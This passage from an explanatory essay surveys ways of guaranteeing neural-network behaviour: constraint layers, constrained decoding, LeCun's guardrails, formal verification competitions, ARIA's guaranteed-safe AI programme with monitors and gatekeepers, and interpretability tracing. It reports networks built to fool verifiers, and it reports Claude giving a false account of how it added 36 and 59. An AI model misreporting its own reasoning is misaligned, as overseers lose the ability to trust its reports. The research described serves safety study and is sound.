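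The three constraints on the pumps form six such groups. For the proposal (130, 10), using only the limit on the total gives (110, −10), and setting only the second pump to zero gives (130, 0). The layer discards both. It keeps (100, 0), (0, 10), (0, 100) and (0, 0), and returns (100, 0) because it is closest to the proposal. This example leaves out a second trained network, which chooses a point on the line when a group of constraints fixes a line instead of a single point.

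The number of groups grows quickly, reaching 21,699 with 20 constraints and 5 outputs. On 1,000 optimization problems with five outputs, CAffNet took about 1.3 seconds, HardNet less than 2 milliseconds, and the conventional program 26 seconds. A lighter version of CAffNet, which uses only single constraints and the largest groups, gave the same results in 0.7 seconds. HardNet violated nearly all the equations in this test, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more constraints than outputs, where HardNet's proof does not apply.

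The same test shows that a network can be guaranteed to satisfy its constraints and still score poorly. The basic version of CAffNet averaged −0.343, where lower is better, compared with −0.349 for the conventional program. A transformer-based version satisfied every constraint just as reliably but scored only −0.158, slightly worse than an ordinary network with a penalty.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the layer to a robot controller only after training. The robot obeyed the safety rules because it didn't collide with anything, but it got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When they trained the controller with the layer in place, the robot arrived near the goal, at almost twice the cost of HardNet, whose robot hit obstacles on the way.

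*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante, Chen and Li, 2025) avoids searching through groups by training a second network whose outputs always satisfy the constraints. The final output is a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. If the first network outputs (70, 50) for the pumps and the second outputs (20, 20), giving the second a weight of one quarter produces (57.5, 42.5), which adds up to 100.

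Engineers must first turn "do not hit the obstacle" into a linear inequality on the commands to a robot's wheels. They do this with a *barrier function*, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The inequality limits how fast this function may fall, and the limit tightens as the robot approaches the edge. Checking a command against this limit requires a model of how the robot will respond. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, prove that a robot with their controller never leaves the safe region, provided that the equations for its motion are correct and the barrier function is valid. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, every command can satisfy the inequality while the robot slides into the obstacle. The CAffNet paper warns that its guarantees do not establish that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system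 is accurate.

### Curved limits and rising curves

Many real obstacles are round, so linear constraints, which have flat boundaries, cannot describe them exactly. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles a curved constraint by replacing it with a linear approximation at the current point, applying a version of HardNet's correction, and repeating both steps.

If the constraint is $y^2\le 4$ and the raw output is 4, successive linear approximations move the output to 2.5, 2.05 and then 2.0006. Each value is closer to the limit of 2 but still above it. HardNet++ adds a damping term that shortens the steps and lets them change the values of satisfied constraints, which HardNet would hold fixed. Without this term, the corrections can stall before they reach the allowed region.

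Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, which brings it below any chosen tolerance but not necessarily to zero. The proof assumes that the constraints change smoothly and at a limited rate, and that wherever there is a violation, moving in some direction reduces the violation steeply enough. One of their constraints, which keeps a robot outside the ellipse $0.51x^2+0.91y^2=1$, breaks this last assumption. At the centre of the ellipse the slope is zero in every direction, so a correction using this constraint alone would leave the robot there. A network with random weights could propose that point, so the guarantee depends partly on where the raw outputs fall.

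In the test, the network planned ten steps ahead under 80 constraints and made 500 corrections to each plan. Over 100 starting positions, the plans never violated the obstacle constraint by more than 0.006 or the equations of motion by more than 0.058. Their objective values were on average 1.4% above the lowest possible, compared with 13.6% for DC3. An engineer could allow for small violations of the obstacle constraint by making the ellipse slightly larger than the obstacle.

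Sometimes the engineer knows the shape of a relationship but none of its limits. A cooling system, for example, should never use less power because the weather got hotter. Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Networks*, build such a rule into the architecture by having the network compute the slope of the curve instead of its height. They pass the slope through a function whose output is always positive and then add up the slopes from left to right:

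$$U(x)=b_0+\int_0^x \sigma\big(b_1+g(t)\big)\,dt,\qquad \sigma(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$$

Here $g$ is an ordinary neural network and the $b$s are trained numbers. The curve rises whatever $g$ computes, but the architecture doesn't determine how steeply. In practice a program adds up the slopes at 50 to 100 points and draws straight lines between them. The curve still rises, but a guarantee that it bends upwards holds only at those points, since the lines between them don't bend.

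### Valid form in language models

A program can check a text's format as the model writes it, even though format, like most properties people want from a text, is not an inequality between numbers. Software that passes a model's output to another program usually needs that output in a format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. In JSON, a calendar entry might have fields for date, topic and duration. A *schema* lists the required fields and the kind of value each can hold.

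In *constrained decoding*, a program enforces a schema by dropping, before each token is chosen, every token that could not lead to a valid text. If a field in the Colosseum example accepts only cities, the program drops "banana", which raises "Rome" from 0.67 to 0.73 and "Paris" from 0.24 to 0.27. The output is then certain to be a city, but it is also slightly more likely to be the wrong one, because the schema accepts "Paris" as well as "Rome".

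The guarantee comes from the decoding program, not from the network's architecture, and it holds whatever the weights are. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the output is valid if the model finishes it. A model that reaches its length limit in the middle of an entry leaves a bracket open, which makes the whole text invalid. In *The Format Tax* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, and unfinished outputs may be one reason the share did not reach 100%.

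Masking forbidden tokens can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose the schema accepts only "New Orleans" and "Chicago", and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "New" as the first token and 0.3 to "Chicago". After "New", it assigns 0.99 to "York" and 0.01 to "Orleans", so its overall probability for "New Orleans" is 0.007. The decoding program must allow "New", because it could lead to a valid answer, but then allows only "Orleans". The system therefore answers "New Orleans" 70% of the time, although that answer would have a probability of only about 2% if the model's own distribution were restricted to the two valid answers.

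*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for this distortion. Constrained decoding multiplies the probability of a complete answer by $1/\prod_t \alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to valid tokens at step $t$. For New Orleans, $\alpha$ is 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, so the probability rises from 0.007 to 0.7. The distortion is largest when the model gives the required format a low probability. Removing it exactly would require computing the total probability of all valid continuations for each possible next token, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes an approximate correction. In its example, a model gives 17 valid texts equal probability, and masking makes their probabilities unequal.

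### Valid entries with wrong contents

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. It also tested three of the models with the provider enforcing the schema, which changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON less often with enforcement (81%) than without it (87%), so a provider's enforcement option may not be as strict in practice as it is in theory.

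Mistakes can be more serious in *tool calls*, outputs that a program carries out as commands. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared tool calls with and without a schema. The Llama and Mistral models it tested produced valid calls every time even without the schema, and adding it did not change how many were correct. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5, so some of the calls it made valid must still have had the wrong contents.

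Constraints can also make the contents of an output worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Without enforcement, many of the correct answers came in broken JSON that a program couldn't use, so the share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models became more accurate with the schema.

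Ray's calendar test is harder to dismiss, because every output was valid both with and without enforcement. A model with 1.5 billion weights created 91.5% of 200 entries correctly when Ray only asked for JSON, and 48.0% when the decoding program enforced the schema. Of the 104 faulty entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes, which calendar software would have accepted.

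If the outputs were already valid, spacing might explain why enforcement still mattered. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that JSON schemas do not specify where spaces can go, that decoding programs place them differently, and that most models are sensitive to these differences. In its tests, constraints raised a Gemma model's accuracy from 73% to between 74% and 80%, depending on the decoding program. Ray's large loss may therefore be specific to one small model and one setup.

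Results for larger models suggest a much smaller effect. *The Format Tax* tested models of up to 32 billion weights on reasoning problems. The models got 61.5% right when they could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoding program also enforced it. Most of the loss came from asking for a format. Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem first and then putting the answer into the required format.

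Some measurements still miss the errors in Ray's test. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores form and content separately, but its content score for tool calls gives half the marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required fields, so Leo's 180-minute meeting would get full marks. A schema that capped meetings at two hours would have rejected it but still accepted a 60-minute meeting. A schema can guarantee 30 minutes only if someone writes 30 into it, in which case the model no longer determines the duration.

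### LeCun's guardrails

A schema can limit the length of a meeting, but it cannot rule out a meeting that will make someone miss a flight, because that requires predicting what happens after the system acts. Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture that makes such predictions. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

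One part of the system estimates the current state of the world. A second part, the *world model*, is a trained network that predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat s_t),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=M(\hat s_t,a_t)$$

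Here $M$ is the world model, $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, and the task cost measures the distance from the goal. The guardrail cost, which training cannot change, rises when a predicted state is dangerous. LeCun notes that this is the same as *model predictive control*, an established engineering method.

LeCun argues against the alternative partly on the grounds that language models accumulate errors as they write. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he adds that developers can train a language model on common questions, but the training will always miss some unusual ones, and the model may answer those with nonsense. A guardrail would apply to every plan, including plans for situations that nobody anticipated. When Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied that he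 had argued for years for something similar, an architecture that lets a system act only to achieve the goals people set for it, and only within guardrails. Crest Africa, which reported the exchange, gives his example of a simple guardrail, "don't run people over".

His view of language models seems to have softened. In the 2024 slides, he says that they cannot be made factual or non-toxic. In Seoul in October 2026, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean outlet iNews24, he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. He still expects much of the safety to come from architecture. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reported that he said recent security incidents with AI agents exposed weaknesses in existing protections, and that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks.

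In LeCun's slides, the guardrail is a cost that the system adds to the task cost. It is therefore a penalty, but it applies whenever the system acts, not only during training. If a dangerous shortcut adds 10 to the guardrail cost and cuts the task cost by 15, the system will choose the shortcut. The designers could prevent this by making the guardrail cost infinite or by excluding dangerous plans from the search, which is closer to what LeCun's reply to Hinton describes.

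Even a strict guardrail applies only to predicted states. If the world model had random weights, the system could choose a plan whose predicted states were all safe and then run someone over. So the architecture guarantees that the system will not choose a plan it predicts to be dangerous, but whether the plan is actually safe depends on what the world model has learned. A car whose cameras miss a pedestrian will predict a street without one, and the guardrail cost will be zero. LeCun's world models also predict an abstract summary of the world that leaves out unpredictable details, some of which could matter for safety.

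Searching for the best plan makes such errors more harmful. Suppose the system compares 1,000 plans, 100 of which are dangerous shortcuts, and the world model classifies 999 plans correctly but labels one of the shortcuts safe. The system then chooses that dangerous plan because it appears both safe and fast.

LeCun has a partial reply. In his slides, the world model can predict a range of possible futures, so the system can plan for the worst of them, and he told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A cautious system could then reject plans with uncertain outcomes. This would help when a pedestrian is only dimly visible to the cameras, but not when the model misses one with high confidence, because both the range of futures and the reliability estimate also come from training. In the same conversation, LeCun suggested that a system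 should try actions with uncertain outcomes to learn from them. He was talking about curiosity in science, but on a public road this would mean choosing actions that a guardrail should reject.

LeCun could also answer that no engineer has a perfect model of anything. dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. The comparison is reasonable, but it replaces a guarantee by construction with evidence from testing. LeCun's design would help with testing because the system predicts what will happen after each action. Engineers can compare the prediction with what happens and retrain the world model where it was wrong, without changing the guardrail. For the simulated robots in the HardNet and CAffNet experiments, a few lines of equations describe the motion exactly. Nobody has such equations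 for a busy street, so engineers would have to measure how often the world model fails to predict a person stepping into the road.

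## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification can cover properties that no architecture guarantees, because it examines one network after training has fixed the weights. Testing every input would take too long. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be $2^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 925 digits. Verifiers therefore calculate what the network could output for a range of inputs at once.

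### Intervals, lines and splitting

The cheapest method, *interval bound propagation*, replaces every number in the computation with a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and it outputs their difference:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The output $y$ is always 0 because it is the difference between two neurons that are always equal. The interval calculation bounds each neuron between 0 and 1, so it bounds $y$ between −1 and 1. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove even that $y$ stays below 0.5. The calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same $x$, so it includes the impossible case where one is 0 and the other is 1. Szász and colleagues call this the dependency problem and note that it can make intervals far too wide for complicated functions.

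*Linear bounds* describe each neuron with a formula in $x$ instead of two numbers. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$, so the verifier computes $x-x$ and gets exactly 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses *zonotopes*, which similarly represent every neuron as a weighted sum of shared variables. Subtracting one neuron from another cancels the shared parts.

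If $x$ can be negative, the graph of ReLU has a bend at zero and no single line matches it. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the verifier can trap it between two lines:

$$\tfrac12 x\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\tfrac12(x+1)$$

The gap between the lines is always 1/2, so the verifier can prove that $y$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is half as wide as the interval result but still not exact. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid for the lower line, and 1/2 gives the tightest bounds here. More advanced verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

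*Branch-and-bound* removes the remaining error by splitting the range. For negative $x$ both neurons output 0, and for positive $x$ both output $x$, so $y$ is exactly 0 in each half. On a real network, the verifier computes bounds for each piece, sets aside the pieces where the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it returns that input as a *counterexample*.

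With ReLU neurons, this process can always finish given enough time. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the verifier has fixed which of these every neuron does, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But $k$ undecided neurons allow up to $2^k$ combinations.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Five inputs describe the situation of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers wanted to prove, for example, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

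Each neuron has two cases, so 300 neurons could have about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that avoids checking most of them. It starts from a standard method for solving linear inequalities and at first ignores the link between each neuron's input and output. It then corrects the neurons whose output doesn't match their input, one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the corrections keep failing. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

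Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means determining whether its variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its first output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and its second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, for example, is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

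If a verifier could quickly decide, for every such network, whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0, it could also quickly solve every such puzzle. No known method solves all large puzzles quickly. Checking a proposed solution is easy, as is running a network on a proposed counterexample.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so it is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the competition's winner needed only about two seconds for many of them. The tools proved 139 of the statements and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of what engineers had hoped to prove was false. The proofs cover only the network's advice, and whether two aircraft collide also depends on the sensors and on how the aircraft respond.

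### The undecidability argument

Some people argue that proofs about AI systems, including proofs of safety, are impossible in principle because AI systems are programs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

These theorems concern programs that can run for any length of time with unlimited memory. A trained network performs a fixed number of operations on each input. A language model that writes at most 1,000 tokens runs its network at most 1,000 times, and its vocabulary and prompt length are also limited. In principle, a computer could enumerate every prompt and every possible reply, so any property that a program can check on a single reply is decidable.

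The theorems come closer to applying when a model works as an agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes in files. An operator can restore the limit by stopping the agent after a set number of steps. Even without a limit, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. People have proved important properties of particular programs, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. A sound verifier can return "unknown" when it cannot decide a case.

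So undecidability doesn't rule out these proofs, but a decidable question can still take far too long to answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need $10^{41}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Bounds and splitting can avoid this enumeration, but only when the bounds are tight enough to settle the question for huge numbers of inputs at once.

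### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven participating tools, and thirteen took part in 2026. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one, which discourages guessing.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, won both times. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. In the main track of 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

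| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | Plans nearly obey grid limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
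| Road-sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | Pixel changes keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 24 benchmarks. The overall 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without these the figure falls to 91%. Some of the other benchmarks exclude the problems that a basic method could solve, so their results understate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

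Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers are the closest to a chatbot. One recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The benchmark then tests whether the small classifier correctly labels every point in a box drawn around many paraphrases of a sentence. In 61% of the boxes, the classifier mislabeled at least one point. Where a box was proved correct, the proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

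The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGGNet16 problems, some of which changed only one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers and were made small to help the verifiers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound results, because most problems with known counterexamples were removed.

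Llama-3.1-405B has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as VGGNet16 and over five million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Researchers have started with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention in GPT-2's first two layers that hold for small changes to the input. On one type of statement, intervals certified 8.5% of cases and CROWN's linear bounds certified 0.2%. CROWN does better than intervals on small models, so the best method for small networks may not be the best for large ones.

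Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how much simplified replacements for parts of a language model can differ from the originals in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They work one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". To cover a whole model, they propose verifying each block separately, then showing that every possible output of one block falls within the input range verified for the next. For the GPT-2 layer they studied most closely, the verified range is still about five times too small.

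Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be appropriate, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. But if a developer wants the prediction to stay the same, that property is false in these cases, and a better verifier could only find the counterexamples faster.

### Architectures that make proofs easier

An architecture can make robustness easier to prove without guaranteeing it. The effect is clearest in networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of it as a list of numbers called the state.

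A *gated* network computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1, the gate, and uses it to mix the old state $h$ with new content $c$:

$$h_{\text{new}}=(1-g)\,h+g\,c$$

Suppose $h$ and $c$ are both 1. The new state is then 1 for any value of the gate $g$. But interval arithmetic bounds each of the two terms between 0 and 1, and so bounds the new state between 0 and 2, because $g$ appears in both terms with opposite signs and the two occurrences are treated as independent. This is the dependency problem again, and the error can grow with every token.

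Other networks multiply each number in the state by a nonnegative factor and then add a term that depends on the new token. If the factor is 0.9 and the old number lies between 0 and 1, the product lies between 0 and 0.9. This bound is exact, and the uncertainty from the old state shrinks at every step.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested both kinds as text classifiers. It measured how large a change to the text a verifier could certify as harmless at distances of up to 1,024 tokens from the change. The interval bounds collapsed on both gated designs but not on the two with non-negative factors, one of which was Mamba, an architecture that some developers use for language models in place of the transformer. The result shows how well the bounds survive a long text, not whether Mamba is more robust.

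Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons could be either active or inactive. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 competition problems that used these rewritten networks and their originals, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 78%. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems showing that networks suited to interval proofs exist for a very wide range of functions, but the known way of constructing them probably takes exponentially many neurons.

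Training affects provability as much as architecture does. Developers can include the verifier's bounds in the loss, so that training favours weights that give tight bounds. In the competition, one network trained this way labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 90% of the same photographs correctly, so training for provability leads to more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

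### From the proved function to the running program

Rounding can make a program's output differ from that of the function a verifier analysed. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds $2^{53}+1$ to $2^{53}$, but gives 1 if it subtracts first.

Szász and colleagues examined how rounding and the order of addition affect a verifier's soundness. They prove that if a verifier rounds its intervals outwards, the intervals always contain the exact mathematical result. The intervals also contain the program's result if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. But if the program may add in any order, a verifier that uses only one can miss results that the program produces. Finding an order that covers them all is probably very hard in general, and simple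 rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always work.

They then tested whether this could matter in practice by altering a network that reads handwritten digits so that it behaved differently depending on how the computer did its arithmetic. One altered network read 98.11% of the digits correctly on one setup and 0.11% on another. They tested ten verifier configurations, including several of β-CROWN, which is part of the current competition winner. Every configuration missed the problem in at least two of the four altered networks, though one of those two never misbehaved on any setup they tried.

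These networks were designed to fool the verifier. In a network from an honest developer, rounding is likely to matter only when two scores are almost equal, and the developer can allow for that by proving that the right label scores higher than the others by a small margin. But a margin doesn't protect a company that verifies a network from a supplier it doesn't trust.

Szász and colleagues suggest that sound verification of running programs will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. They also mention *fixed-point* arithmetic as an alternative. It stores every number as a whole multiple of some small step, such as 1/1,024. Adding such numbers is exact unless the total is too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its calculations.

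In 2026, VNN-COMP changed how it handles rounding. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1, and a tool offers as a counterexample an input that produces 0.99995. Earlier competitions accepted such small discrepancies, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for disproving it. Under the new rules, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organizers run the network themselves with fixed software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results could still differ on another computer.

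Proofs get less scrutiny than counterexamples, which are easy to check by running the network. The competition does not yet require tools to supply a proof that another program can check, so a user who relies on a proof must also trust the program that produced it. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organizers may never notice. To help catch such errors, two of the benchmarks contain problems with answers known in advance or with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 across all benchmarks.

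### Guaranteed safe AI

Keeping the same label when a few pixels change is a long way from not hurting anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending verification from a system's outputs to their effects. Their approach needs a world model of the system's surroundings, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. A typical guarantee would have the form

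$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the world model and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as one in a million. In LeCun's design the system uses its world model to choose actions. Here the verifier uses the model to prove something about the system, ideally before anyone switches the system on.

The drone controller in VNN-COMP is a small example. One network controls the drone, and another was trained to imitate how the drone moves. α,β-CROWN proved that the condition for stable flight holds in 68 of 80 regions. If the second network imitates the drone badly, the real drone may crash even though the proofs are correct.

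The main objection is that a proof needs an exact specification and a model of what the network affects, and these do not always exist. For a power grid, engineers can write down the safe voltages and the equations for how electricity flows. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the specification might be that the advice harms no patient, but nobody has an exact definition of that harm or a model of how millions of different patients will understand the advice and act on it. A proof that relies on a bad model could also be worse than no proof, because people might stop looking for problems.

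Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and that its assumptions should be cautious where possible. A model for a self-driving car can assume that someone might step out from behind any parked car at up to two metres per second, rather than predict which pedestrians will step into the road. The guarantee then covers every pedestrian who moves no faster than that, but the car may have to drive very slowly on every street with parked cars. Assumptions cautious enough to cover everything might prevent the car from driving at all.

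The British government's research agency ARIA funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple used to direct. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that a specification can limit how much a system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so it doesn't have to rule out all harm. Ammann also writes that a monitor can compare what happens while the system runs with what the world model allows, and a simpler backup controller can take over when the two don't match.

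These replies work well for power grids and aircraft, where engineers have good equations and a backup controller has a safe action to take. They do much less for the medical chatbot. A monitor can't easily detect that a patient at home has misunderstood some advice, and no one can limit the probability of harm without first defining harm. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over more of the work of finding proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding tools to help people write and audit specifications. Those tools may reduce mistakes, but some important kinds of harm may still be impossible to specify.

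The programme has also changed direction. In early 2024, it planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for this work because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

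Neither reason for the change was a failure of the mathematics. The first goal is now much closer to what verification can already do. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, software components with formal proofs, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Writing such proofs used to take experts a very long time, and the programme expects AI to do most of that work. When a language model writes a firewall and a proof that it blocks forbidden traffic, a small program can check the proof without analysing the model, so the number of weights in the model doesn't matter.

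## Whether an interpretable architecture makes outputs checkable

The small program that checks a firewall proof does not examine the internal workings of the language model that wrote it. Other researchers want to study those workings because they hope people could catch bad answers by following how a network reaches them, even in areas like medical advice, where nobody can write an exact specification.

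Seeing a network's weights, understanding its computation, and knowing that its output is right are different things. Anyone who downloads Llama-3.1-405B can see all 405 billion weights and every number the network computes while producing an answer. Understanding the computation means being able to explain those numbers well enough to predict how the network will handle untested inputs. Knowing that an output is right may require neither. For example, if the network adds two numbers, anyone can check the sum on paper.

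Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, makes the first of these distinctions in reply to a physicist's slide that called AI systems black boxes. People who use a model over the internet can't look inside it. The company that holds the weights can, but it doesn't fully understand what it sees. Henry compares this to the position of biologists studying a worm with 302 neurons, who have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

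### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produced particular answers. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million *features* in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and a person can label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

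For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a different process.

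The model's account is a false description of its computation, but it is a good argument that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can check each step. The traced mechanism describes the computation more accurately but gives less reason to believe the answer, because a rough estimate can be too far off. If the first path had produced 89, the answer would have been 85, the nearest number ending in 5.

A person can check one answer with any valid argument, even one the model never used, but a developer who wants to know how the model will behave on other sums needs the real mechanism. The model can also use that mechanism in unexpected places. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The model predicted the year 1995, and when the researchers swapped in a feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

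### What the tracing leaves out

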